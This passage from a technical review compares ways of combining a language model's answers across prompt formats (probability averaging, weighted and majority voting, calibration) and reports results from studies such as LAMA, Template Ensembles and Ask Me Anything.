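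Liao and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets with an 11-billion-parameter version of T0, an open model trained to follow many kinds of prompt. The average score was 60.7% across all the candidate formats and 63.5% for the selected ones. The gain ranged from 10 points on CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, to almost nothing on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. These gains come from finding a better format. They did not report the ensemble's accuracy, so it is unclear whether keeping all the formats would have done better.

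The method used to make the pseudo-labels had little effect on the final score, which was 63.5% with averaged log-probabilities, 63.0% with majority voting, and 62.7% with averaged probabilities. Skipping the confidence filter lowered the score from 63.5% to 63.0%.

Of nine formats tested on RTE, the two least accurate, at 73% and 76%, also agreed least with the pseudo-labels. The selected format was the most accurate, at 86%, but its agreement was only 0.4 points higher than that of two formats with 82% accuracy. Agreement was 9 to 12 points higher than true accuracy for every format, so it could help rank formats but not replace a benchmark score. A small set of labelled questions was worse for ranking them, because five formats tied for first place, including the best and the worst.

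Liao and colleagues also replaced some of the formats with deliberately poor ones. When they replaced half, the selected format scored 59.0%, compared with an average of 54.9%. When they replaced 80%, the advantage shrank to about half a point, as expected when weak formats produce most of the pseudo-labels.

### Weighting by confidence

Another label-free rule gives more weight to formats in which the model is more confident. Confidence can be measured by entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads it evenly across the answers. Most tests of this rule involve models that match images or sounds to short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so the results may not carry over to language models.

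Confidence is a poor guide if some wordings raise it whatever the input. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, found that an image model gave high scores to descriptions containing "person", even in tasks unrelated to people. Weighting 247 descriptions by raw confidence was hardly better than weighting them equally. They then corrected each description's scores by subtracting its average scores on other images, much as contextual calibration corrects for a model's response to "N/A". With this correction, average accuracy over 16 datasets was 67.4%, compared with 66.1% for equal weights.

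In *Leveraging Prediction Entropy for Automatic Prompt Weighting in Zero-Shot Audio-Language Classification*, El Khoury, Zanella and colleagues (2026) combined 35 descriptions for classifying sounds. Majority voting scored 72.0% on average, and weighting each vote by the inverse of its entropy raised this to only 72.1%. A more elaborate method searched for the weights that made the combined predictions most confident while keeping them close to those of a standard description, and it scored 73.2%. This method was sensitive to its settings, and its accuracy fell to 71.3%, below majority voting, when the team made the constraint to stay close to the standard description ten times stronger.

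### How often a plain majority is enough

Even perfect weights may improve little on a plain majority vote. For the three independent formats with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, a plain majority scores 78.8%. The log-odds weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, so the best format outweighs the other two combined and the weighted vote scores 80%. No weighting could gain more than this 1.2 points over the majority, and errors in the estimated accuracies could easily cancel the gain.

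Ai and colleagues found gains of similar size when they combined four fairly strong language models on three datasets, using weights estimated without labels. Their best methods beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On MMLU, the weighted vote scored 90.4%, below the best single model's 91.0%. The gain over majority voting reached 14.2 points in some combinations that included weaker models, because the models' accuracies were unequal and weighting helped more.

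Weighting also helped more when the models made the same mistakes. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time and weighted voting 24.8%. Across all of MMLU, weighted voting beat majority voting by about one point.

Smith and colleagues also compared ways of combining hand-coded rules into labels for training a classifier, and majority voting worked best on all three tasks. De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, chose majority voting to combine the labels of 11 language models. They cite earlier studies in which majority voting beat more complex methods, including Dawid and Skene's, for groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. A complex method has more quantities to estimate, so chance patterns in the votes can look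 like differences in reliability.

Weighting can help most when some formats are much worse than others, but removing the bad ones may be enough. In El Khoury and colleagues' tests, discarding the higher-entropy half of the descriptions and taking an unweighted majority vote of the rest scored 72.3%, slightly more than keeping them all and weighting by entropy.

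## Experiments that average the model's probabilities over formats

Averaging probabilities uses information that voting discards, because a format that ranks the right answer a close second still adds to that answer's total. Two teams reported large gains, one on factual recall and the other on text classification. A 2025 comparison on newer models found that averaging made scores steadier on some models but lowered accuracy.

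### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, which tests whether a language model can complete sentences that state facts. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For each relation, the team wrote one sentence with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object. The prompt for the fact about Dante is "Dante was born in ___". The model is correct if it gives the right word the highest probability in a list of about 21,000 words.

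The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. Every answer is a single token, so answer length can't affect the comparison. BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, did best. The smaller version, BERT-base, scored 31.1%, and BERT-large scored 32.3%.

Some of the wrong answers were nearly right. BERT-large's first choice for "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" was "dogs", but the label was "dog". It also completed "Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party" with "Labour", which was wrong because the Australian party spells its name "Labor".

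### Mined and paraphrased prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, suspected that the handwritten prompts failed to elicit some of BERT's knowledge. They used two methods to collect up to 40 alternative prompts for each relation.

The first method was to mine Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives the prompt "x was born in y". When the words that express the relation come before the subject, as in "The capital of France is Paris", a grammatical analysis gives "capital of x is y". Mining produces varied prompts, but some of them only weakly express the relation.

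The second way was to translate an existing prompt into German and back, keeping the most probable results. This turns "x shares a border with y" into "x has a common border with y" or "x adjoins y".

Small edits to a prompt could change accuracy a lot. Replacing "in" with "at" in "x plays in y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. The more two prompts differed in wording, the more they tended to differ in which facts they succeeded on, though the correlation was only 0.25.

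### Averaging probabilities and averaging logarithms

Jiang and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. For a subject x, a candidate answer y and K prompts t₁ to t_K, the score is

score(y) = (1/K) × [log P(y | x, t₁) + … + log P(y | x, t_K)]

Linear averaging takes the mean of an answer's probabilities across formats. Log-linear averaging takes the mean of their logarithms, which ranks answers by the product of their probabilities, so a very low probability in one format can rule an answer out.

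The two methods can disagree. Jiang and colleagues give BERT's predictions for the company behind DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software, which convert to these probabilities:

| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| ___ released the DirectX | 0.17 | below 0.05 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Linear averaging picks Intel because the first prompt favours it so strongly. Intel's average probability is at least 0.15, against 0.13 for Microsoft. Log-linear averaging picks Microsoft, which scores −2.07, against −2.18 or lower for Intel. A majority vote also picks Microsoft, by two prompts to one.

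In the team's tests with mined prompts, log-linear averaging was more accurate, but it can give one bad format more influence. In the first section's example, three formats gave "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, and linear averaging put "yes" at 0.38. Log-linear averaging lowers it to 0.30, so the one confident format outweighs the other two even more.

Jiang and colleagues also tried unequal weights:

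score(y) = w₁ log P(y | x, t₁) + … + w_T log P(y | x, t_T)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The team fitted a separate set for each relation by maximizing the probability of the correct answers on about 950 other facts from Wikidata. The prompts contained no solved examples, but the method needed far more labelled data than a few-shot prompt. The methods in the previous section mostly estimate weights without labels.

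### How much came from combining prompts

Jiang and colleagues raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% with the manual prompts to 34.1% with the best single prompt for each relation and 39.6% with the weighted ensemble. The "best single" prompt is the one that did best on the training facts. Any-format accuracy was 52.6%. The 34.1% and the 39.6% come from different sets of prompts, which the table keeps separate, so the total gain can't be split into 3 points from better prompts and 5.5 from combining them.

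| Model and prompt set | Manual | Best single | Top five, equal weights | Fitted weights | Any-format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, manual and paraphrased | 31.1% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% | 47.9% |
| BERT-base, manual and mined | 31.1% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 52.6% |
| BERT-large, manual and paraphrased | 32.3% | 35.9% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| BERT-large, manual and mined | 32.3% | 39.4% | 38.4% | 43.9% | 56.1% |

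With the mined prompts, BERT-base gained half a point from choosing a better prompt and 8 points from combining prompts. BERT-large gained 7.1 points from the better prompt and 4.5 from combining. Averaging BERT-large's top five prompts equally scored a point lower than using its best prompt alone, so the ensemble beat the best prompt only with fitted weights or fewer prompts.

The fitted weights tended to favour one prompt. For religion, "x who converted to y" got 0.615 of the total weight. With equal weights, the best number of prompts was usually two or three for the mined set and five for the paraphrases.

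The religion prompt also had the largest gain that Jiang and colleagues list, 60 points over the manual prompt. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) found that this was because the manual prompt, "x is affiliated with the y religion", calls for an adjective such as "Christian", while the labels are nouns such as "Christianity". The new prompt produced answers in the form the grader accepted. A 60-point gain on one of 41 relations raises the overall average by about 1.5 points, so such a mismatch can account for a noticeable part of an overall gain.

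Adolphs and colleagues also showed that a single prompt could match the ensemble if it contained solved examples. With ten examples whose subjects resembled the one in the question, BERT-large scored 44.8%, compared with 43.9% for the weighted ensemble, and the model ran only once per question. The examples helped most when the relation was ambiguous. For "Rodmarton is a ___", BERT-large predicted "farmer" when given no example. With the example "Nantmor is a village", it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. The ensemble may have helped partly in the same way, by clarifying what kind of answer the test required.

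Examples did not always help. BERT-large scored 10.5% on a smaller set of facts about births and deaths. Ten examples lowered that score to about 7%, while Jiang and colleagues' ensemble raised it from 10.5% to 11.3%.

### Whether one prompt gives a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues had noticed that other sentences worked better than theirs for some relations and worse for others. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, since a right answer is evidence that the model has stored the fact, but a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt was poorly worded. They compared a poorly worded prompt to a query for "is-working-for" that returns nothing because the database lists the relation as "works-for".

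Jiang and colleagues added a reason to expect such failures in language models. A model may have learned Obama's birthplace from "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" and still fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in ___". If the lower-bound argument is right, better prompts bring the score closer to the true amount of knowledge but never above it.

The argument depends on right answers coming from stored facts, but a model can also guess correctly. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% on LAMA. "French" is the correct answer to 60% of the questions about native language, and "Antarctica" to 72% of those about continent. A prompt that makes a model more likely to output these words can raise its score without helping it recall anything.

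To reduce this effect, Jiang and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaged, so that "French" counted no more than any other language. Guessing the most common answer then scores only 2.2%. On this measure, the weighted ensemble raised BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points instead of 8.5. The best single prompt from the mined and manual set scored 21.3%, below the manual prompt, although it had scored slightly higher on the usual measure. Some of the 8.5-point gain therefore came from doing better on common answers.

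### Recalling facts or learning them from the training pairs

The training facts can also teach a prompt which answers are likely, even though Jiang and colleagues made sure that none of them appeared in the test. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that training facts of this kind, such as where Dante was born, help to predict test facts, such as where John Donne was born.

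A simple classifier trained only on the words in each subject's name, without any language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right. It learned, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It scored 62.0% on the manufacturer relation.

To test whether prompts could use such patterns too, Zhong and colleagues replaced BERT's parameters with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned. They then searched for prompts that made this model give the right answers. Their own method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model instead of choosing words. It still found prompts that produced some correct answers, mostly by making the model output the most common answer. These correct answers can only have come from the training pairs.

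Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into an easy part with 10,546 facts and a hard part with the other 23,493. A fact was easy if at least one of three models could predict it from the training pairs without BERT's stored knowledge. The models were the simple classifier and two versions of BERT retrained after the team had randomized all or some of their parameters. The table shows how BERT-base did on each part with prompts from four methods. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, searches for strings of tokens that raise the probability of the right answers.

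| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

Jiang and colleagues' prompts gained 5.5 points on the easy facts and only 1.3 on the hard ones. AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones, and one of its prompts made BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position the test asked about. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence that a different prompt can bring out stored knowledge.

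This division is an imperfect test. BERT may also have stored many of the easy facts, and other patterns in the training pairs may predict some of the hard ones. Zhong and colleagues also did not test the weighted ensemble, so how its 39.6% divides between the easy and hard facts is unknown. Its weights are also fitted to labelled facts, so its gain could be larger on the easy facts too.

A harder version of LAMA leaves out facts that a model could guess from a name, such as the birthplace of someone with an Italian-sounding name. On this version, the manual prompts scored 21.8%, less than the 23.8% from always giving the most common answer. Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts scored 28.7%, so their gain did not depend on clues in the names, although giving common answers could still have contributed to it.

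*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tested the role of common answers by removing the subject from the prompt. BERT-style models predicted much the same range of answers with or without the subject. They also gave similar answers on a new dataset whose correct answers were distributed very differently. Prompts scored higher when their answers without a subject more closely matched the dataset's mix of correct answers. The paper concludes that earlier scores had measured this match more than the ability to recall facts.

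These results undermine the claim that a LAMA score is a strict lower bound. Part of the score can be guesswork, and fitting prompts or weights to labelled facts can increase that part. There is still good support for the weaker claim that a single prompt can miss facts the model has stored. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested BERT-style models and newer language models with many prompts per fact, and found that the models held more knowledge than even the best prompt revealed.

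*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one suitable context, such as when it sees the original source text up to the missing word. It knows the fact only if it can recall it however someone phrases the question, including in reverse. The lower-bound argument is about encoding, so better prompts can show that a model has encoded more facts without showing that it will give them to an ordinary user.

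### The gap between BERT and ERNIE

Jiang and colleagues also tested ERNIE, a version of BERT with added information about people, places and other named things. ERNIE led BERT-base by 1.0 point with the manual prompts (32.1% to 31.1%) and by 4.2 points with the weighted ensemble of mined and manual prompts (43.8% to 39.6%). They suggested that differences between good models may become clearer when evaluators ask questions effectively.

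Their other results show that the size of the gap depended on the ensemble weights, which were originally fitted to each model separately. When both models used BERT's weights, ERNIE scored 40.5% and led by only 0.9 points. When both used ERNIE's weights, BERT scored 39.5% and trailed by 4.3 points. Most of ERNIE's lead therefore depended on using its own weights, while BERT did almost equally well with either set. The ensemble may have revealed knowledge in ERNIE that the manual prompts missed, or ERNIE may have been better at exploiting patterns in the training facts. Zhong and colleagues' division of the facts could help distinguish these explanations, but they did not apply it to ERNIE.

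### Averaging formats drawn at random

An evaluator who has no labelled questions can draw a few formats at random and average the model's probabilities over them with equal weights. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested this after measuring format sensitivity in 21 models with 770 million to 70 billion parameters. They used four classification tasks: SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), AG News (four news topics), TREC (six types of question) and DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry).

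The formats combined different wordings before the text and the label with different separators, such as spaces and line breaks, giving 216 formats for SST-2 and 168 for each of the other tasks. The program compared the probabilities of the possible labels.

Voronov and colleagues tested whether good formats transfer between models by running the same 30 formats on each of 19 base models and comparing each model's ten best. For each pair of models, they divided the number of formats on both top-ten lists by the number on at least one. Only a few pairs scored above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared formats. Two lists chosen at random would share about three. The best formats often differed even between models from the same family.

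The best formats also changed with the number of solved examples and with the way the program read the probabilities. The team also could not find individual wordings to avoid. For the model Falcon 40B, "sentiment:" was one of the worst ways to introduce the label on average, but it was part of the model's best format for film reviews.

Averaging removes the need to find the best format for each model. Voronov and colleagues averaged the probabilities linearly with equal weights and called the method Template Ensembles.

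For most models, accuracy improved little beyond four or five formats. Smaller ensembles were less reliable because one poor format had more influence. Early on, the team tried majority voting but rejected it because it did badly on tasks with many classes. They give no figures, but the reason may be that with 14 labels, a model can easily pick a different one under each of five formats. Averaging can still give the right answer then if the model ranked it second under most formats.

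The table compares one format with the average of five, with and without contextual calibration (the correction based on an empty input such as "N/A"). Numbers in brackets are standard deviations in points.

| Model and task | One format | Five averaged | One format, calibrated | Five averaged, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, SST-2 | 83% (14) | 95% (1) | 88% (13) | 94% (3) |
| Llama 2 70B, TREC | 41% (7) | 42% (9) | 51% (6) | 57% (2) |
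| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SST-2 | 87% (13) | 94% (1) | 90% (9) | 95% (0) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DBPedia | 56% (12) | 64% (6) | 85% (11) | 95% (2) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TREC | 39% (9) | 47% (1) | 44% (6) | 49% (2) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, AG News | 77% (18) | 89% (2) | 80% (8) | 84% (1) |

On SST-2, averaging the probabilities raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy 12 points above the single-format average of 83% and reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. Averaging the scores of five separate formats would have left the expected accuracy at 83% and, if the scores were independent, reduced the standard deviation only to about 6 points. So combining the probabilities corrected many individual answers. The best single format might still have done as well as the ensemble.

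The gain varied widely between tasks. On TREC, averaging raised Llama 2 70B's score by only 1 point, while calibrating a single format raised it by 10. On DBPedia, averaging raised Llama 3's score by 8 points and calibration raised it by 29. If most formats push a model towards the same label, averaging keeps that bias, but calibration can correct it. Using both methods gave the best result in four of the six rows.

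None of these ensemble results are zero-shot, because every prompt contained two solved examples. The team had also excluded models whose accuracy did not reliably improve when given examples. Formats may matter less in a zero-shot test of this kind, which would leave an ensemble less variation to remove. Falcon 40B's standard deviation on SST-2 was 5 points without examples and 17 with two, though the increase was partly because the examples also varied between runs.

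### A later test with more tasks

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared Template Ensembles with other ways of reducing format sensitivity. They tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters each, on 52 tasks with two to four possible answers. The formats differed only in details such as capitals, spacing and option numbering. The prompts again contained two solved examples, which stayed the same throughout.

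Averaging five formats significantly reduced the spread between the best and worst results on four of the eight models. But it lowered accuracy compared with a single format, because one format sometimes did much worse than the rest and distorted the average. Voronov and colleagues had also noticed that one poor format could harm the ensemble, although their ensembles still scored higher on average.

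The studies may disagree partly because they compared the ensemble with different baselines. Voronov and colleagues used the mean accuracy of single formats, while Seleznyov and colleagues used the median over formats for each task. A few very bad formats lower the mean much more than the median. For example, if five formats score 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 50%, the mean is 84% and the median is 90%, so an ensemble that scored 88% would be above the mean but below the median. The studies also used different tasks, models and formats, which could also explain the disagreement.

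Another method, batch calibration, did better than averaging. For each label, it averages the log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on each question. This removes a general bias towards one label, much as contextual calibration does, but it uses real questions instead of an empty input. It raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. It also adds almost no computation, while an ensemble of five formats requires running the model five times.

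Batch calibration works less well when one answer is correct much more often than the others, because it treats the imbalance as a bias. To test this, Seleznyov and colleagues changed the datasets so that one label was correct for 90% of the questions. They ranked five methods using a measure that accounts for unequal classes. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, which put it behind a single uncorrected format at 2.7. Template Ensembles ranked 3.3 on the unbalanced data and 3.5 on the original data, behind the single format both times.

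Format sensitivity also fell when the program compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading the answer the model wrote. For Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average standard deviation across formats from 16 points to 1.5, without any averaging over formats. The other seven models' scores also varied less, though the difference was usually much smaller.

Larger models' scores varied less across formats. On ten of the tasks, the average spread with single-format prompts was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a few tasks, the spread for the two larger models still reached 8 to 10 points. Probability averaging needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold, so for these two models Seleznyov and colleagues combined each model's answers across formats by majority vote.

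## Experiments that combine the model's answers by vote

In 2022, Arora and colleagues ran a large early trial of voting over prompts. With their method, an open model with 6 billion parameters scored higher than the published results for GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on 15 of 20 benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the questions, and voting usually added only a few points. Few later trials test votes over formats on newer models. In those trials, voting mostly gave small gains over a good single prompt, except in one where researchers had first tuned the prompts on labelled data.

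### How Ask Me Anything works

In CB, the model decides whether a claim is true, false or neither according to a passage. One passage ends with "Who said the arachnids had to be totally organic?", and the claim is "arachnids had to be totally organic". Arora and colleagues' method, Ask Me Anything, handles this in four steps:

1. The model rewrites the claim as a question. Its prompt contains five solved examples of rewriting, such as turning "the balloon popped" into "Did the balloon pop?" The result here is "Did arachnids have to be totally organic?"
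2. A second prompt gives the model the passage and the new question, after three solved examples of answering questions from a passage. The right answer is "no", which corresponds to the label "false".
3. Other chains of prompts repeat the process with different solved examples or another kind of question, such as a "who" or "what" question, multiple choice or fill-in-the-blank. Each task has three to six chains, and each chain casts one vote.
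4. Weak supervision weights the chains' votes and combines them.

The last step uses Varma and colleagues' method to find chains that share errors, but accounts for at most one such pair. The team instead used a plain majority vote for five tasks whose answers do not come from a short list of labels.

The method is not strictly zero-shot, because the prompts contain solved examples. On many tasks, the examples demonstrate only general skills, such as turning a statement into a question. But the AG News prompt includes three news articles with their correct topics, so it is an ordinary few-shot prompt with an extra summarizing step.

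The weights also depend on the other questions in the test, because the team estimated them from all the test questions, without their labels, plus 1,000 unlabelled training questions. This gives the model no answers, and leaving out the training questions lowered scores by at most 0.4 points on the three tasks where the team tried it. But someone with a single question could not calculate such weights, though they could still take a majority vote.

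### Restricted answers and open questions

Arora and colleagues compared formats on GPT-J-6B before combining any answers. The restricted prompts contained eight solved examples and an instruction to output particular words, such as "True or False". The second row of the table adds contextual calibration, the correction based on an empty input. In WSC, the model must identify the noun that a pronoun refers to.

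| Format | CB | WSC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted answers | 22.0% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Restricted answers, calibrated | 58.9% | – | 59.2% |
| Fill in the blank | 48.2% | 56.0% | 62.5% |
| Open question | 83.3% | 69.2% | 62.0% |

CB has three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%, well above the restricted prompt's 22.0%. With a similar restricted prompt, the model never correctly gave the label "false". Calibration alone recovered 37 of the 61 points between the restricted prompt and the open question, so a bias towards some labels probably explains much of the difference. On RTE, the open question scored only 9 points higher than the restricted prompt and slightly lower than filling in a blank.

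The exact question also affected the score. For a WSC sentence about Mark going to the park with his dog, the model could answer "What does 'his' refer to?" or the more precise "Whose dog?" The model scored 69.2% on questions of the first kind and 74.7% on those of the second.

To find out why open questions worked better, the team searched a 2% sample of the Pile, GPT-J's training text. Phrases typical of restricted prompts, such as "true or false?", appeared 222 times. Yes/no questions appeared 378,379 times, and questions with words such as "who" and "what" appeared 639,573 times. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because the search patterns for questions match almost any question, while those for restricted prompts match only a few exact phrases. The counts also don't establish that open questions worked better because they were more common in the training text.

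Results from other models fit this explanation but also allow another. Rewriting raised scores by 11 to 12 points on average in three families of base models, but by only 2.9 points in T0, which had trained on many zero-shot prompts. T0 may have adapted to a different style of prompt. The method also requires the model to write questions, which T0 did poorly.

Across all 14 models, single chains scored an average of 10.2 points higher than ordinary few-shot prompts. The paper's abstract gives this as the gain from the whole method, but the figure doesn't include voting.

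### What the vote added

The next table separates the effect of rewriting the questions from the effect of combining the answers for GPT-J-6B. The left three columns show results from three ordinary few-shot prompts per task, each with three solved examples, and the right three show results from the rewritten questions. ANLI is a hard three-round test of whether a claim follows from a passage, and the Amazon task sorts text into nine product classes.

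| Task | Ordinary: average | Majority | Weighted | Rewritten: average | Majority | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 23.8% | 17.9% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 83.9% |
| RTE | 53.5% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 61.4% | 66.0% | 75.1% |
| WSC | 46.2% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 74.7% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| ANLI round 1 | 33.4% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 34.6% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| ANLI round 2 | 33.2% | 32.9% | 32.2% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 37.9% |
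| ANLI round 3 | 35.4% | 36.5% | 34.6% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 40.9% |
| AG News | 70.3% | 70.7% | 75.0% | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| Amazon | 61.9% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 67.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Mean | 44.7% | 43.2% | 47.6% | 59.6% | 61.7% | 63.6% |

Majority voting over the ordinary prompts lowered the mean score by 1.5 points. The largest losses were on CB and WSC, where the average prompt was wrong more often than right. Weighting raised the mean by 2.9 points, but the entire gain came from CB, which has only 56 test questions. On the other seven tasks, weighting lowered the mean by about half a point.

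Rewriting the prompts raised the mean score by 15 points before any vote. Majority voting then added about 2 points, and weighting the votes added almost 2 more. The 15 points don't measure the effect of wording alone, because the rewritten prompts also contained different solved examples. The team had also used CB, RTE, WSC and AG News to decide which formats worked best.

The table leaves out COPA, where missing answers lower the chains' average. StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, had the same problem. Its chains averaged 76.3%, and their majority vote scored 87.9%. Over the 15 tasks with complete results, majority voting beat the average chain by 4.5 points. Without COPA and StoryCloze, the gain was 2.2 points.

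The team also compared the vote with the single chain that had scored highest on labelled data. The majority vote beat this chain on 13 of the 15 tasks. Its average lead was 1.4 points over all 15 tasks, or 1.0 without COPA and StoryCloze. The chosen chain may not have been the best one on the test questions, but this is still the trial's best evidence that combining answers can raise scores more than picking a good format does.

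On the five tasks without a short list of labels, voting added only 0.3 points on average to the score of a single chain, and on three of the five it lowered the score by 0.1. Some of these tasks depend on facts the model must have stored. When asked for the name of the dog in *Tom and Jerry*, GPT-J answered "Fido" instead of "Spike". If the model has not stored the name, asking the question in several ways is unlikely to produce it.

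### The case for weighting rests mostly on RTE

Arora and colleagues weighted the prompts' votes because the prompts differed in accuracy and tended to make the same errors. They tested sets of five prompts on CB, RTE and WSC. The best and worst prompts differed by 12.1 points when only the solved examples varied and by 9.6 points when the template varied. The average Jaccard overlap between two prompts' errors was 0.42 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

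They compared these overlaps with 0.25, the overlap expected from two prompts that are each 60% accurate and make independent errors. But the prompts that differed only in their examples seem to have averaged about 37% accuracy on CB and 56% on RTE. Independent errors at those accuracies would give overlaps of about 0.46 and 0.28. Much of the measured overlap may therefore come from low accuracy, so it is weak evidence that the prompts shared errors for other reasons.

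With the rewritten questions, weighted voting beat majority voting by an average of 1.0 point over 15 tasks. It did better on six tasks, the same on five, and worse on four, by at most a point each. Most of the advantage came from RTE, where weighted voting gained 9.1 points, or 25 more correct answers out of 277. Without RTE, the average advantage was 0.4 points. The 1.8-point gain on CB came from a single question.

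The gain on RTE depended on modelling shared errors. When the method treated all five chains as independent, the weighted vote scored 65.1%, slightly below the majority vote's 66.0%. Accounting for dependence between chains raised it to 75.1%. Weights based on labelled data gave 71.4%, but they reflected only each chain's accuracy, not its dependence on other chains.

On StoryCloze, by contrast, weighting the chains as if they were independent scored 82.2%, nearly 6 points below the unweighted majority vote. Allowing for dependence between the chains raised the score to 87.8%, almost the same as the majority vote.

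The weights took little time to compute. On RTE, finding them took about 84 seconds, while running the prompts took 8,310 seconds. A chain often needs two model calls, one to write the question and one to answer it, so five chains can take ten calls per test question. An evaluator who makes those calls can calculate both kinds of vote from the same answers.

### A strictly zero-shot test on T0

Arora and colleagues also ran one test without solved examples. They gave the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 ten prompt formats from a public collection for each of four tasks, and combined the answers. One of the tasks, WiC, is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

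| Task | Average format | Majority vote of ten | Weighted vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 45.4% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| WiC | 50.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| WSC | 65.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| RTE | 64.6% | 60.6% | 69.7% |
| Mean | 56.5% | 60.0% | 62.6% |

Majority voting raised scores by 3.6 points on average, and weighted voting by 6.1. CB again raised both averages considerably. On the other three tasks, majority voting lost 0.3 points on average, with a loss of 4.0 on RTE, while weighted voting gained 3.1. On WiC, T0 stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing with either kind of vote.

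The averages in the table come from T0's original paper, which may have used a different set of formats, so part of the apparent gain could come from that difference. The results also don't include the best single format, so they can't show whether the vote would have beaten a carefully chosen format.

Ask Me Anything's own prompts worked less well for T0. Their weighted vote scored 50.0% on CB and 59.2% on RTE, about 10 points below the weighted vote of the public formats on each task. Rewriting prompts in a way that helps one model can therefore hurt another, even with the same method for combining answers.

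Agreement between formats can also be used to train a model. In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give consistent answers to different prompts for the same unlabelled question. The trained model outperformed T0 on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points. Training changes the model, so its scores don't measure what the original model could do with better prompts.

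### The comparisons with GPT-3 and self-consistency

With ordinary few-shot prompts, GPT-J-6B beat GPT-3's published few-shot score on one of the 20 benchmarks. The average rewritten chain beat that score on seven, and the final combined answer beat it on 15. Majority voting on every benchmark would have beaten it on 12 and tied it on CB.

Seven of these 15 wins were by less than 2 points, including 0.1 points on both StoryCloze and a test of film reviews. Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, GPT-J scored 63.9 and GPT-3 scored 63.0. Without the Amazon task, on which GPT-J scored 68.2% and GPT-3 scored 41.9%, GPT-3 would have led by half a point. GPT-J had already scored 62.5% on that task with ordinary few-shot prompts.

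GPT-3 still scored well above GPT-J on BoolQ (77.5% to 67.2%) and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge (29.9% to 19.6%). On BoolQ, the full method raised GPT-J's score by only 0.7 points over its ordinary few-shot prompts.

The result also depended on which small model was used. With the same method, BLOOM-7.1B, an open model of similar size, beat GPT-3's published scores on only five benchmarks. On the first round of ANLI, BLOOM's prompt chains averaged 33.5%, but their weighted vote scored 31.5%, below the model's ordinary few-shot score of 34.9%. In all these comparisons, GPT-3 answered without rewriting or voting, so the gaps in scores reflect differences in both model and prompting.

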